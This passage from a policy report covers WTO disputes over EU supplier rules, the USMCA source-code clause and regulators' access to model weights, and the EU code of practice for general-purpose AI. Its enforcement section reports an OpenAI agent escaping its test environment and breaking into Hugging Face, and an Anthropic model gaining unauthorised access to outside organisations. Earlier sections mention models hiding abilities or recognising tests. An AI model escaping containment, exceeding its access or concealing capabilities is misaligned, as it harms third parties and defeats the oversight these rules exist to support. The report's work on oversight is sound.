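China sent written comments to the Commission on 17 April. MOFCOM, its commerce ministry, said the proposal could violate WTO agreements on goods, services, subsidies and technical barriers, asked the EU to delete the provisions on countries, and threatened countermeasures. China raised the matter at a WTO meeting in May, according to Yicai Global's *China Raises Concerns Over EU Cybersecurity Act Revision and Industrial Accelerator Act*, and again in June at the WTO's Council for Trade in Services.

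The June statement is the most relevant to AI. Kanth (2026), in *China slams EU's revised Cybersecurity Act, alleging protectionism*, reports that China cited the EU's own commitments to open its market in software implementation, data processing, database services and computer repair. China said the proposal would prevent high-risk suppliers from maintaining equipment they had sold and restrict remote data processing from a designated country. A Chinese company that sells access to an AI model over the internet could make almost the same argument, since its customers send data to a server abroad and get an answer back. It would still have to show that one of the EU's listed services covers AI.

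Two trade lawyers largely agreed with China, though both had professional ties to the dispute. One is Van den Bossche, a former chair of the WTO's Appellate Body who now advises the law firm King & Wood. In *Preliminary Thoughts on the European Commission Proposal for the Cybersecurity Act 2.0* (2026), he considers the goods and services claims strong because the proposal excludes suppliers based on where they come from. He is less sure about the TBT Agreement because no WTO ruling has decided whether a law about a supplier's nationality lays down product characteristics.

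The other lawyer, Geraldo Vidigal, wrote a legal opinion at the request of a Belgian law firm. According to the Amsterdam Center for International Law's summary (2026), the main problem is that a company established in the EU and owned and controlled by EU nationals could never count as a high-risk supplier, whatever it did. Vidigal would prefer stricter security rules and checks for every supplier.

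The Commission replied briefly in its published impact assessment that the options were compatible with WTO law because any restrictions on trade would be justifiable by the aim of secure supply chains. Van den Bossche calls this a bold assertion without supporting analysis, and the passages he quotes support his criticism. The Commission also promised a TBT notification, but the EU had not made one by 20 July, six months after the Commission published the proposal.

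Around the end of November 2026, EU governments dropped the power to designate countries. Le Monde Informatique's *l'UE renoncerait à classer la Chine parmi les pays à risque* (2026) reported that Chinese manufacturers such as Huawei could still face restrictions, because the Commission would assess individual companies instead. The Parliament still has a say, and at least one of its members has criticised the decision.

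A rule that shut out AI models from a named country would be open to all of China's arguments. A rule against particular developers, based on evidence about their conduct, would be easier to defend, especially if it could also cover domestic developers. Neither rule would do much about a dangerous model from a trusted country.

### What happens to a ruling

If China did bring a case against the EU, it could expect a final decision, which is no longer true of every WTO dispute. A panel's ruling is not binding while an appeal is pending, and since December 2019 the Appellate Body has lacked the three members it needs to hear one, because the United States blocked new appointments. A losing government can therefore appeal and leave the case unresolved.

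The EU, China and several other members have agreed to send their appeals to arbitrators under an interim arrangement, the MPIA. The United States has not joined. In 2025, arbitrators under the MPIA largely sided with the EU in a dispute with China over Chinese court orders that stopped patent holders from suing abroad.

A dispute over a European law on Chinese AI models could thus end in a binding judgment. The United States could probably block a judgment on a similar American law, and China could do the same if the United States complained about a Chinese rule.

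Even a final ruling has limited force. The WTO can't strike down a law or award damages for past losses. It can only let the winner withdraw trade benefits from the loser, which hurts a large economy if the winner is also large. After Antigua won the gambling case, arbitrators let it retaliate against the United States by up to $21 million a year, which American lawmakers could ignore. The United States did not reopen its market to Antiguan betting companies. Indonesia won the clove cigarette case but later settled for other trade benefits, and the American ban stayed in place.

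Small countries sometimes get results from WTO complaints. The EU changed its sardine labelling rules in 2003 after losing a dispute to Peru. But the change did Europe little harm, and no European government considered sardine labelling a security matter. A large state is unlikely to give up a frontier safety rule it considers vital because of a complaint from a country with little trade to withhold.

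WTO notifications of draft regulations rose by more than half over the years when the Appellate Body stopped working. Part of the rise may only reflect more regulation, but governments evidently still see some value in telling each other about their drafts.

### Does fear of a challenge delay regulation?

Evidence that trade rules deterred a government from regulating would include a minister's stated reason for a delay, or legal advice that led to a weaker draft. Campaigners often say that trade rules have this effect, and companies often say that a proposal they dislike breaks WTO law, but neither claim shows that an official changed course.

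New Zealand's tobacco policy is one of the clearer cases. In 2013 its government announced that it would introduce plain cigarette packets but might delay the law until the legal challenges to Australia's version were over. Parliament did not pass the law until 2016. Even here the WTO was only part of the reason for the delay, because a tobacco company was also suing Australia under an investment treaty and could have won compensation, which WTO panels cannot award.

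The Commission, however, proposed the Cybersecurity Act with hardly any analysis of WTO rules, so fear of a complaint did not stop it. Governments that retreated did so because they feared economic retaliation, according to TechCentral.ie's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* (2026), which cites Politico. Germany and Spain had earlier cited both retaliation and the cost of building AI infrastructure as reasons for resisting a ban on Huawei and ZTE equipment, according to The Next Web's *Germany and Spain push back on Brussels’ plans to ban Huawei gear* (2026). Governments also doubted that the EU had the power to decide matters of national security, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026).

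Legal arguments may still have helped China. They could have made its threat to retaliate look like a response to rule-breaking rather than bullying, and given governments that already disliked the proposal a respectable reason to oppose it. But Van den Bossche, who had good reason to look for signs of concern about WTO law, found no explicit mention of it in the Council's list of issues that member states had raised.

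The EU adopted a broader AI Act than the draft it had notified. That is weak evidence against a deterrent effect, at least for an economy with its own trade lawyers and a market that few developers want to leave. A small country has more to fear from a warning letter. It may not be able to tell a sound legal claim from a bluff, and a developer can threaten to keep its model out of that market at little cost to itself. If the ministry then drops its plan before publishing a draft, the WTO records neither a notification nor a trade concern, so its figures can't show how often this happens.

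## The USMCA source code clause and evaluators' access to models

A government that tests an AI model for safety has to decide how much of the model its evaluators need to see. Some trade agreements limit what it may ask for. The best-known limit is Article 19.16 of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), a free-trade pact in force since 2020. The article restricts demands for a company's source code, the text of a program as programmers write it.

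### What evaluators need to see

Customers of a closed model see only the answers that get past its safeguards. Suppose a government laboratory asks such a model 500 questions about growing a pathogen, and the model refuses nearly all of them. The laboratory learns that the refusals work on those questions, but not what the model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards, or for a thief who copied the weights and trained the refusals away.

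To find out, the laboratory needs a version without the safeguards. With the weights, it could also, for example, train the model further to bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss, or check the model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. Training records could show whether the model had already seen the test questions. Code is most useful for checking the safeguards, for instance to see whether customers get the same filter that the laboratory tested.

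Access to a model's weights allows experiments that no customer can run, but researchers still can't reliably read a model's reasons from its weights. A commentary in the Canadian magazine Policy Options (2026) therefore overstates what weights reveal when it describes access to them as the difference between auditing an automated decision and taking the developer's word for it.

### What the clause forbids

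The official text of the clause is in the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023). A member country may not require a software owner from another member to hand over its source code, or give access to it, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. The ban also covers any algorithm expressed in the code. The chapter explicitly leaves open whether digital products are goods or services, so that question, which complicates the TBT Agreement, matters much less here.

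The clause protects only owners from the other member countries. Canada may not demand an American developer's code as a condition of entering its market, but the United States may, and Canada may demand code from a French or Chinese developer. Because the leading North American developers are American, the clause mainly restricts Canada and Mexico.

Members of Congress (2025) warned the US trade representative that the clause would pre-empt American rules on AI. Strictly, it would do so only where those rules apply to Canadian and Mexican software, but lawmakers may not want to exempt foreign companies from a rule that binds domestic ones. Any of the three governments can still demand the code for software it buys, because the chapter does not cover public procurement.

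Under the exception in the article's second paragraph, a regulator or court may require a company to make code available for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", as long as there are safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

### Does "specific" cover a test of every model?

On the narrow reading, the exception for specific examinations does not cover routine testing before release. A law that makes every developer hand over code before release sets a general condition for entering the market, which the clause's first paragraph bans. If a routine test counted as a specific examination, a government could avoid the ban by calling any demand for code an examination. Policy Options reads the exception this way and concludes that regulators get access only after harm has occurred and someone has complained.

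The broad reading rests on the words "inspection" and "examination". Authorities inspect factories and examine banks on a schedule, without suspecting anyone, so these words would add little if the exception required a complaint. The text does not mention harm. "Specific" could mean only that the request must identify a product and a purpose. That would rule out a permanent right to browse a company's code but allow a test of one named model for one defined danger.

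The broad reading fits the wording better, but it doesn't adequately address the worry about evasion. A government could avoid the problem by testing every model without its code and asking for code only when the results or a tip from an employee gave it a reason. That request would be specific under either reading. No panel has settled the point. *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026), kept by the trade compliance association ICPA, listed no completed panel report on the digital chapter as of October 2026.

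The exception covers disclosure "to the regulatory body", but two of the American proposals, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, rely on private verifiers. If Canada also relied on private verifiers, they might have no right to see an American developer's code even when a government inspector would.

### Are weights source code?

The agreement defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". The Governments of Korea and Singapore (2022) used almost the same words in their digital agreement, so how this definition is interpreted matters beyond North America.

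Model weights may not count as source code, because training produces them rather than a programmer, and the file of numbers does nothing until a separate program uses it. The clause also protects an algorithm only if it is "expressed in that source code", which is hard to say of numbers stored in another file. The clause could still be read to cover weights, because running a model is a sequence of steps that obtains a result, and the weights determine what most of those steps do. Weights are also among an AI company's most valuable assets, so a clause meant to stop governments from extracting software secrets would miss its purpose if it protected only the program.

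A panel would start from the ordinary meaning of the words, so the clause probably does not cover weights. The technology industry does not seem confident that it does. In its comments on the agreement, CCIA (2025), a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, asked for a new promise covering weights. This is weak evidence, because lawyers often ask for explicit confirmation of rights they think their clients already have.

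| What the evaluator asks for | Does Article 19.16 restrict it? |
|---|---|
| A version without safeguards, run on the developer's servers | No, because the evaluator never sees the code |
| Weights | Probably not |
| Training data and records | Probably not, apart from any code among them |
| Code for training or safeguards | Yes, unless the exception applies |

A government can therefore run a demanding capability test without touching the part of the model that the clause most clearly protects.

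If Canada did need the code, it could also invoke the agreement's security exception. *Comments on the Operation of the USMCA* (2025), by the software industry association BSA, describes this exception as "self-judging", meaning that each country decides what its own security requires. BSA was responding to the claim that the digital chapter conflicts with American limits on data sales to China. By the same reasoning, Canada could demand code to find out whether a model helps people build biological weapons. The argument would be much less convincing for an audit of hiring software.

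### How other agreements word it

The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), signed a few months before the USMCA, has an older version of the clause. Later versions are in two agreements with Singapore, the UK Government's *UK-Singapore Digital Economy Agreement* (2023) and the European Union's *Agreement on digital trade* (2024).

| Agreement | What governments may not demand | Main exception | Conformity assessment bodies |
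|---|---|---|---|
| CPTPP | Code of mass-market software, other than software for critical infrastructure | Governments may require changes to code; no general right of access for regulators | Not mentioned |
| USMCA | Code, and algorithms expressed in it | A "specific" investigation, inspection or examination | Not mentioned |
| UK–Singapore | Code, including algorithms expressed in it | Investigations, inspections and examinations, and checks on compliance with standards | Designated bodies may demand access |
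| EU–Singapore | Code | Access before or after sale, to enforce laws with legitimate aims | Included, even private ones with delegated powers |

The UK–Singapore agreement drops the word "specific" and allows access for "the monitoring of compliance with codes of conduct and other standards". If Britain adopted a standard for frontier testing, even a voluntary one, this wording would give its regulator a reason to ask a Singaporean developer for code.

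The EU-Singapore Digital Trade Agreement lets authorities demand source code "either prior to or following" sale, whereas the USMCA leaves the timing open. A footnote in the EU-Singapore agreement lists "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" among the aims that can justify a demand. The agreement was in force by early February 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU-Singapore Digital Trade Agreement enters into force* (2026).

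*Key points on EU-Singapore Digital Trade Agreement* (2025), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, warned that even this wording might make it harder to check whether companies comply with the AI Act. EDRi's *EU adopts Digital Trade Agreement with Singapore despite warnings* called for negotiators to remove such clauses or redraft them to guarantee regulators' access. BEUC's concern seems overstated for tests that a law requires, because the text explicitly allows access before sale. It is more reasonable for research that no law yet requires, because access is allowed only to enforce an existing rule.

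### Washington's change of course and the WTO agreement

For years the United States was the main promoter of source code clauses. In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for such a clause, and for proposals on data flows and server location, in the WTO's talks on electronic commerce. It did so to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies. BSA calls this a "failed digital trade retreat" and says nearly 100 members of Congress criticised it.

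The agreement from those talks has no source code clause. It covers subjects such as electronic signatures, consumer protection, government data and customs duties on electronic transmissions. In *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026), the Washington technology think tank ITIF considers it a much weaker version of the USMCA's digital chapter, because it neither guarantees data flows nor bans governments from requiring local data storage.

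Its legal status is also disputed. It has 67 participants, about 40% of WTO members, but India and others have blocked the consensus needed to add it to the WTO's rules. In March 2026 the participants announced interim arrangements for applying it among themselves. At a meeting in July, Pakistan and India objected that the arrangements would use WTO staff and institutions without the other members' agreement, as Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reported. The United States said at the same meeting that the deal "is not a WTO agreement". Countries bound only by WTO rules can therefore still ask for source code, subject to the TBT Agreement's limits on unnecessary requests and its protection for trade secrets.

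### Tariffs as a substitute for legal claims

The second Trump administration has relied more on tariffs than on legal complaints. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he said discriminated against American technology companies.

Canada had already given way on its digital services tax, which fell mostly on large American firms. Trump broke off trade talks over the tax in June 2025. On 29 June, a day before collection was due to begin, Canada announced that it would rescind the tax, and it completed the repeal in March 2026. No panel considered whether the tax was legal, and ICPA expects the case to serve as a precedent for further demands. The trade conflict continued after the concession, with Canada suspending a later round of talks in August 2026 and both countries imposing new restrictions in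 September.

The tax was unrelated to AI safety, but a rule on model testing would apply to many of the same companies. In March 2026, the US trade representative's annual list of trade barriers already included Canada's plans for a "sovereign cloud", meaning government data kept on servers beyond the reach of foreign law. Canada has no AI law in force for the US to target. In September, it closed a consultation on labelling AI content, tracking serious incidents and monitoring AI agents.

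In other deals, partners have agreed to accept American product standards. In 2025 the EU and the United States said they intended to recognise each other's car standards, and Japan said it would accept cars certified in the United States without further tests. These terms affect AI only where it is part of the car, as in driver assistance. They don't cover frontier models, but the industry has proposed a similar arrangement for AI.

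### The 2026 review and a proposed AI annex

The USMCA requires its members to review it after six years and decide whether to extend it. On 1 July 2026 the United States refused to renew it "in its current form", according to White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026). The agreement stays in force, with a review every year, and expires in 2036 unless the three leaders confirm an extension. Article 19.16 has not changed, but its supporters and opponents can now try to rewrite it at each annual review.

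CCIA wants to preserve the existing text and add an annex on AI. Under the annex, the three governments would:

- not require disclosure of weights "as a condition for marketing an AI application"
- avoid "arbitrary numerical thresholds" of users or computing power that disadvantage specific suppliers
- rely on open, industry-developed consensus standards where these exist
- accept the results of conformity assessment done in each other's territory

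The first promise would cover model weights, which Article 19.16 probably misses, and CCIA's list includes no exception for investigations. The second could become an argument against compute thresholds like the one in the July FRONTIER Act. A government could reply that its threshold was neither arbitrary nor aimed at anyone. The third would favour having private committees write the technical detail.

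Mutual recognition may matter most for a country that imports its frontier models. Under the TBT Agreement, Canada has to accept an American test result only if Canada is satisfied that the test gives equivalent assurance. CCIA's proposal does not state that condition. If the United States adopted an undemanding test, Canada could have to accept the result for models sold to Canadians.

CCIA's wording would still allow a government to require technical documentation or to test a model on the developer's own servers, so Policy Options goes too far in arguing that the annex would prevent Canada from adopting the kind of oversight that Britain and the EU have. The commentary also treats the annex as an American proposal because, it argues, CCIA's requests have a record of becoming government policy. But by mid-October, ICPA had found no published government text on model weights.

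In a letter from Members of Congress (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Jan Schakowsky asked the US trade representative to eliminate the source code clause, arguing that it makes AI companies harder to regulate proactively. They also asked whether officials had discussed the clause with technology executives. Comments for the 2027 review are due on 12 January.

### Keeping secrets without blocking tests

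Companies have good reason to fear forced disclosure. A government can demand source code as a condition of market access and then pass it to a local rival, and even BEUC accepts that such demands tend to lead to theft of intellectual property. China's WAPI rule, which required foreign manufacturers to get technology through Chinese vendors, shows how a security requirement can make companies dependent on their competitors. Sharing a frontier model's weights also creates a safety risk, because each copy gives thieves another chance to steal the weights, and they could then run the model without its safeguards.

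The 2025 congressional letter is only partly right to call the clause redundant. WTO rules already oblige governments to protect trade secrets that companies submit for approval, as the letter says, but those rules only cover what a government may do with a secret once it has it. Article 19.16 limits whether the government may ask for it at all, which protects a company that distrusts the government itself.

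CCIA replies to critics that there is no credible evidence that the digital rules constrain any reasonable change in American law. That may be true, but it does little to reassure Canada and Mexico, which have to regulate American developers.

Policy Options proposes two fixes that would keep the clause. One is a written confirmation that the agreement's general exceptions, which draw on Article XIV of the GATS, cover non-discriminatory measures necessary to govern high-risk AI. The other is a right to audit defined categories of algorithmic systems on a fixed schedule, without waiting for a complaint. The commentary focuses on labour and consumer regulators, so negotiators would have to add frontier models to the categories open to audit.

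Borrowing from the EU–Singapore text would be simpler. If Article 19.16 allowed access before release and extended it to conformity assessment bodies, a standing test would no longer depend on the meaning of "specific". The existing duty to prevent unauthorised disclosure could stay, and governments could strengthen it by having evaluators work on the developer's premises or on a sealed server, without taking a copy.

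## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

Governments can avoid a legal fight over access to models if developers agree in advance to provide it. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others have promised the EU that outside evaluators may test their models with most or all safeguards removed. The promise is in the code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that 13 independent experts drafted in a little over nine months, without a standards body.

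### The duties behind the code

The AI Act has extra duties for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced models in capability. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is one of them, a tenth of the threshold in the July FRONTIER Act. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, the developer of such a model must:

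- evaluate it with standardised, up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattacks

None of this specifies which tests a developer should run or how much risk is too much. Article 56 made the AI Office responsible for getting a code written by 2 May 2025 to fill in these details. If there was no adequate code by 2 August 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself.

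### Three drafts in nine months

The AI Office picked 13 experts to lead four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. Nine of them wrote the chapter on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. They included developers, small firms, academics, AI safety experts, copyright holders and civil society groups.

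Nobody voted on the text. The chairs published each draft, collected comments in writing and at meetings, and decided what to change.

| Date | Step | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | First plenary meeting | 0 |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft | 1½ |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft | 2½ |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft | 5½ |
| 2 May 2025 | Legal deadline passes | 7 |
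| 10 July 2025 | Publication | 9½ |
| 2 August 2025 | Developers' duties begin | 10 |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement powers begin | 22 |

EN 18286 took about four times as long as the code to reach publication after the Commission's request, and ISO/IEC 42001 took more than five times as long. The code's chairs had some advantages over JTC 21, though. The Act was final when they started, and they could overrule an objection without reaching consensus. They still missed the legal deadline by ten weeks, and developers got the final text only 23 days before their duties began.

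The chairs also saved time by leaving technical detail open. The code often asks for methods that are "at least state-of-the-art" instead of naming particular tests. This requirement rises as the field improves, but developers and the AI Office may disagree about what the state of the art is.

### What the safety chapter requires

Under the code, a developer whose model may pose severe risks needs a framework, a document that explains how the developer manages those risks. The framework defines tiers of risk, describes the safeguards for each tier, and estimates when the developer will reach the next tier. The developer must finalise it at least two weeks before releasing the model, give the AI Office an unredacted copy, and review it at least once a year.

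The developer then identifies the risks. Four are compulsory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- humans losing control of a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

It must also look for other systemic risks, for example to privacy or public health, but it decides which of them its model poses.

For each risk, the developer runs evaluations. Its testers should try at least as hard as a realistic attacker would to get dangerous help from the model, and should guard against the model hiding its abilities. They need a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, plenty of computing power, and enough time, which the code suggests is at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

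Next, the developer compares the results with its own tiers, allows a safety margin, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk. ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, does not require a company to hold back a system that fails the company's own criteria. But the code doesn't set the limit either. Each tier must be measurable and based on what the model can do, but one developer could set its limit for biological risk well above another's.

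Safeguards include filtering the training data, teaching the model to refuse, and initially giving access only to vetted users. The developer must also protect the weights against insiders and against outside groups comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. The code lets the developer judge whether to expect an attacker that could spend far more, such as a foreign intelligence service. A model is exempt from the security measures if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

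Independent outside evaluators must also assess the model, unless it is no riskier than one that has already been through the process or the developer searched early and found no one qualified. A public call that stays open for 20 business days counts as a search. The exception for failed searches could matter a lot, because few organisations can test models for biological weapons risks, and a developer that offers unattractive terms may well find nobody.

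After release, the developer must give some independent researchers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

The developer must send the AI Office a report on the model by the day of release, with the test results, random samples of the model's answers, and the reasons for going ahead. It doesn't have to wait for a reply before releasing the model. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send a shorter report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. In this respect the code is much weaker than the licence proposed in the American MONITOR Act.

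If something goes wrong, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

| What the model led to | Days to report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 |
| A death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 |

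The reporting deadline is counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved in the incident. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved.

### How much is left to interpretation

Commitment 8 divides responsibility for these risks within the company into four jobs: overseeing risk management, managing the risks day to day, monitoring how well that management works, and giving the board assurance that it works. Developers divide the jobs among their board, executives and staff "as suitable" for their structure. They must also provide "appropriate" resources and promote a "healthy risk culture".

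The code leaves open whether a developer would breach it by having its chief scientist both run the training of new models and monitor their risks. It sets out a detailed arrangement that counts as compliance, under which the executive who monitors risk must not also run research, except at smaller companies. But a developer may comply in other ways, and it could argue that combining the roles is suitable because nobody else understands the models well enough.

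On 28 October 2026, more than 15 months after the code was published, the European Commission released *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to read this one commitment. It interprets the commitment as lawyers interpret statutes, by its wording, the surrounding law and its purpose. The report concludes that the division of responsibilities needs clarification most, and offers a checklist for it. That division is also the most detailed part of the commitment, so the vaguer parts of the code may need at least as much explanation.

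Developers also have a regular channel for discussing what the code means. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. An understanding reached in the taskforce could affect safety as much as the original wording did, and the wider public would have had no chance to comment on it.

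### Legal effect

Signing the code is voluntary, and a signatory may withdraw at any time. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. But the code states that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

| | Harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal | Code of practice | Developer's own method |
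|---|---|---|---|
| Available for general-purpose models? | Not yet | Since July 2025 | Yes |
| Presumption of conformity? | Yes | No | No |
| What the developer has to show | That it follows the standard | That it follows the code | That its measures satisfy the Act |

Signing the code mostly changes how the European Commission's AI Office supervises a company. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they keep their commitments. Other developers must explain how their own measures meet the law, for instance by using the code as a benchmark, and may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

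The original *Article 56 Codes of practice* allowed the Commission to give a code "general validity" in the EU. In a 2025 client briefing, *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya saw signs that the code could become a model for binding rules. The 2026 version of the article no longer includes the power to grant general validity, so the Commission would now need another way to extend the code further.

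### The standards meant to replace it

Under the Act, developers may rely on the code only "until a harmonised standard is published". Article 40 extends the presumption of conformity to general-purpose models and requires the Commission to request standards for them "as applicable", according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*.

The Commission does not appear to have made such a request, and its existing one covers only high-risk systems. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reported that the Commission was putting off standards for general-purpose models to test the code first.

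Waiting to request a standard makes sense because a committee could use the experience of applying the code. It also means the code will probably last for years. If the Commission sent a request in January 2027 and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the first standard would gain legal effect in June 2030.

Article 55, read literally, would stop developers from relying on the code once a standard is published, but the standard would give no presumption of conformity until the Commission cited it. For EN 18286, the gap between publication and citation was two and a half months. The Commission could avoid this problem by letting developers rely on the code until it cites the standard.

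### Who signed

According to the Commission's most recent list, 21 companies have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

An earlier version of the list had 28 full signatories. Eight have since disappeared from it and one has joined. The eight are little known and include Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, so their departure probably makes little difference to frontier safety.

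The larger gaps in the list of signatories are Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. All three have released powerful models for anyone to download, so they cannot recall them later. The Act still applies to these companies if they offer such models in the EU, and open-source models are not exempt from the systemic-risk duties.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that on 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

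The AI Office first used its powers three weeks later, on 24 August, when it sent requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. This account comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such developers. Mätzler found the AI Office very cooperative before August and more demanding afterwards. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

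By then, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment in July and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result.

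*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act regulates companies that place models on the EU market, while the OpenAI agent got out during testing. In the Commission's favour, Article 55 explicitly covers risks from a model's development. Signatories to the code go further and promise to manage risk throughout a model's life, including before release. If a court read the Act narrowly, those promises would be harder to enforce, because the AI Office gets its powers from the Act, not the code.

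The incidents also tested the reporting rules. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business press, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. Yet a Euractiv headline said that OpenAI had notified the EU under the AI Act. Both could be true if the notice arrived after the post. The code gave OpenAI five days to report a serious breach after learning that its model was involved, so it could have published first and still met the deadline.

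As of late November, the Commission had apparently only asked questions. Three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers called for full enforcement in an open letter to the European Council, which brings together the member states' leaders. They wanted evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also objected that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to check claims about test results and computing power.

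They have a point, since the developer defines the tiers, runs most of the tests and writes the report. The AI Office can run its own evaluations, but the unit responsible had 36 staff when its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The 2026 amendments in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) promise the AI Office "adequate resources", but these are subject to the normal budget procedure, so no particular number of testers is guaranteed.

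### Complaints about the drafting

#### Special access for developers

In April 2025 the German group LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, the group behind the complaint about JTC 21, argued that large developers had privileged access to the chairs. Developers had their own workshops, while most other participants had to submit short questions online and vote for the ones they wanted answered. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) confirms that the chairs held separate workshops for developers, though it also invited comments through a survey.

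Part of the explanation is Article 56 of the Act, which says the AI Office may invite developers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society and academics "may support the process". The chairs also needed to know whether a proposed test was feasible, and often only the developers could tell them. But the chairs could have published the minutes of these workshops or let a few independent experts attend. Without minutes, outsiders can't tell which changes the developers obtained.

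The final text suggests that AI developers did not get everything they wanted. It includes a promise to let critics publish within 30 business days, which a company free to write its own rules would be unlikely to make. But the exception for developers that cannot find an evaluator suits them well.

#### Overreach

Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Google signed but warned that the rules could slow AI in Europe and expose trade secrets.

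External evaluation is a good test of Meta's claim. Article 55 requires adversarial testing but doesn't say who should do it, and a recital mentions internal or independent external testing "as appropriate". The code makes external evaluation the default, so it does ask for more than the Act spells out. The Commission answers that companies may comply in other ways. This is correct, but it only partly reassures a company that may have to justify every difference between its approach and the code.

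#### Unelected chairs

In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected that the third draft made it effectively voluntary to assess some risks, including those to fundamental rights and democracy. They thought the chairs were rewriting a decision lawmakers had made. The final code requires developers to consider fundamental rights when they look for risks, but risks to those rights are still not on the compulsory list.

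The code's unelected chairs made a political choice when they decided which risks every developer must assess. But the code could not take effect unless the Commission and the member states both found it adequate, and either could have refused. The public could also see who the chairs were, read the drafts for free and compare them. JTC 21 does not routinely offer any of this, although its standards carry more legal weight.

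The main weakness is that the Commission and the member states judged a finished text only weeks before the duties took effect. They had a strong reason to accept it even if they disliked parts of it, because rejecting it would have left developers without guidance.

### Developers and governments outside Europe

Foreign companies took part on the same terms as European ones. At least eight of the 21 full signatories are American, including most of the leading developers. Some of the chairs were also based outside Europe, including Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, at Stanford University. But no major Chinese developer has signed, so the AI Office has to supervise some of the most widely used open models without the commitments it has from American companies.

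Governments outside the EU had a much smaller role. The national authorities that Article 56 invites to take part are those of EU member states. International observers could follow the working groups but had no say in approving the code. This limited foreign role is also why the code would not count as an international standard under WTO law.

In April 2025 the United States government's mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft code. The code went ahead, and three months later most of the large American developers signed it.

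CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the code's safety chapter could shape what is expected of frontier developers worldwide. A company that has written a framework and hired outside evaluators for Europe can offer much the same elsewhere at little extra cost. A country without frontier developers could ask for copies of those documents, though it would have had no say in what they should contain.

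## California's SB 53 and the standards available for frontier model testing

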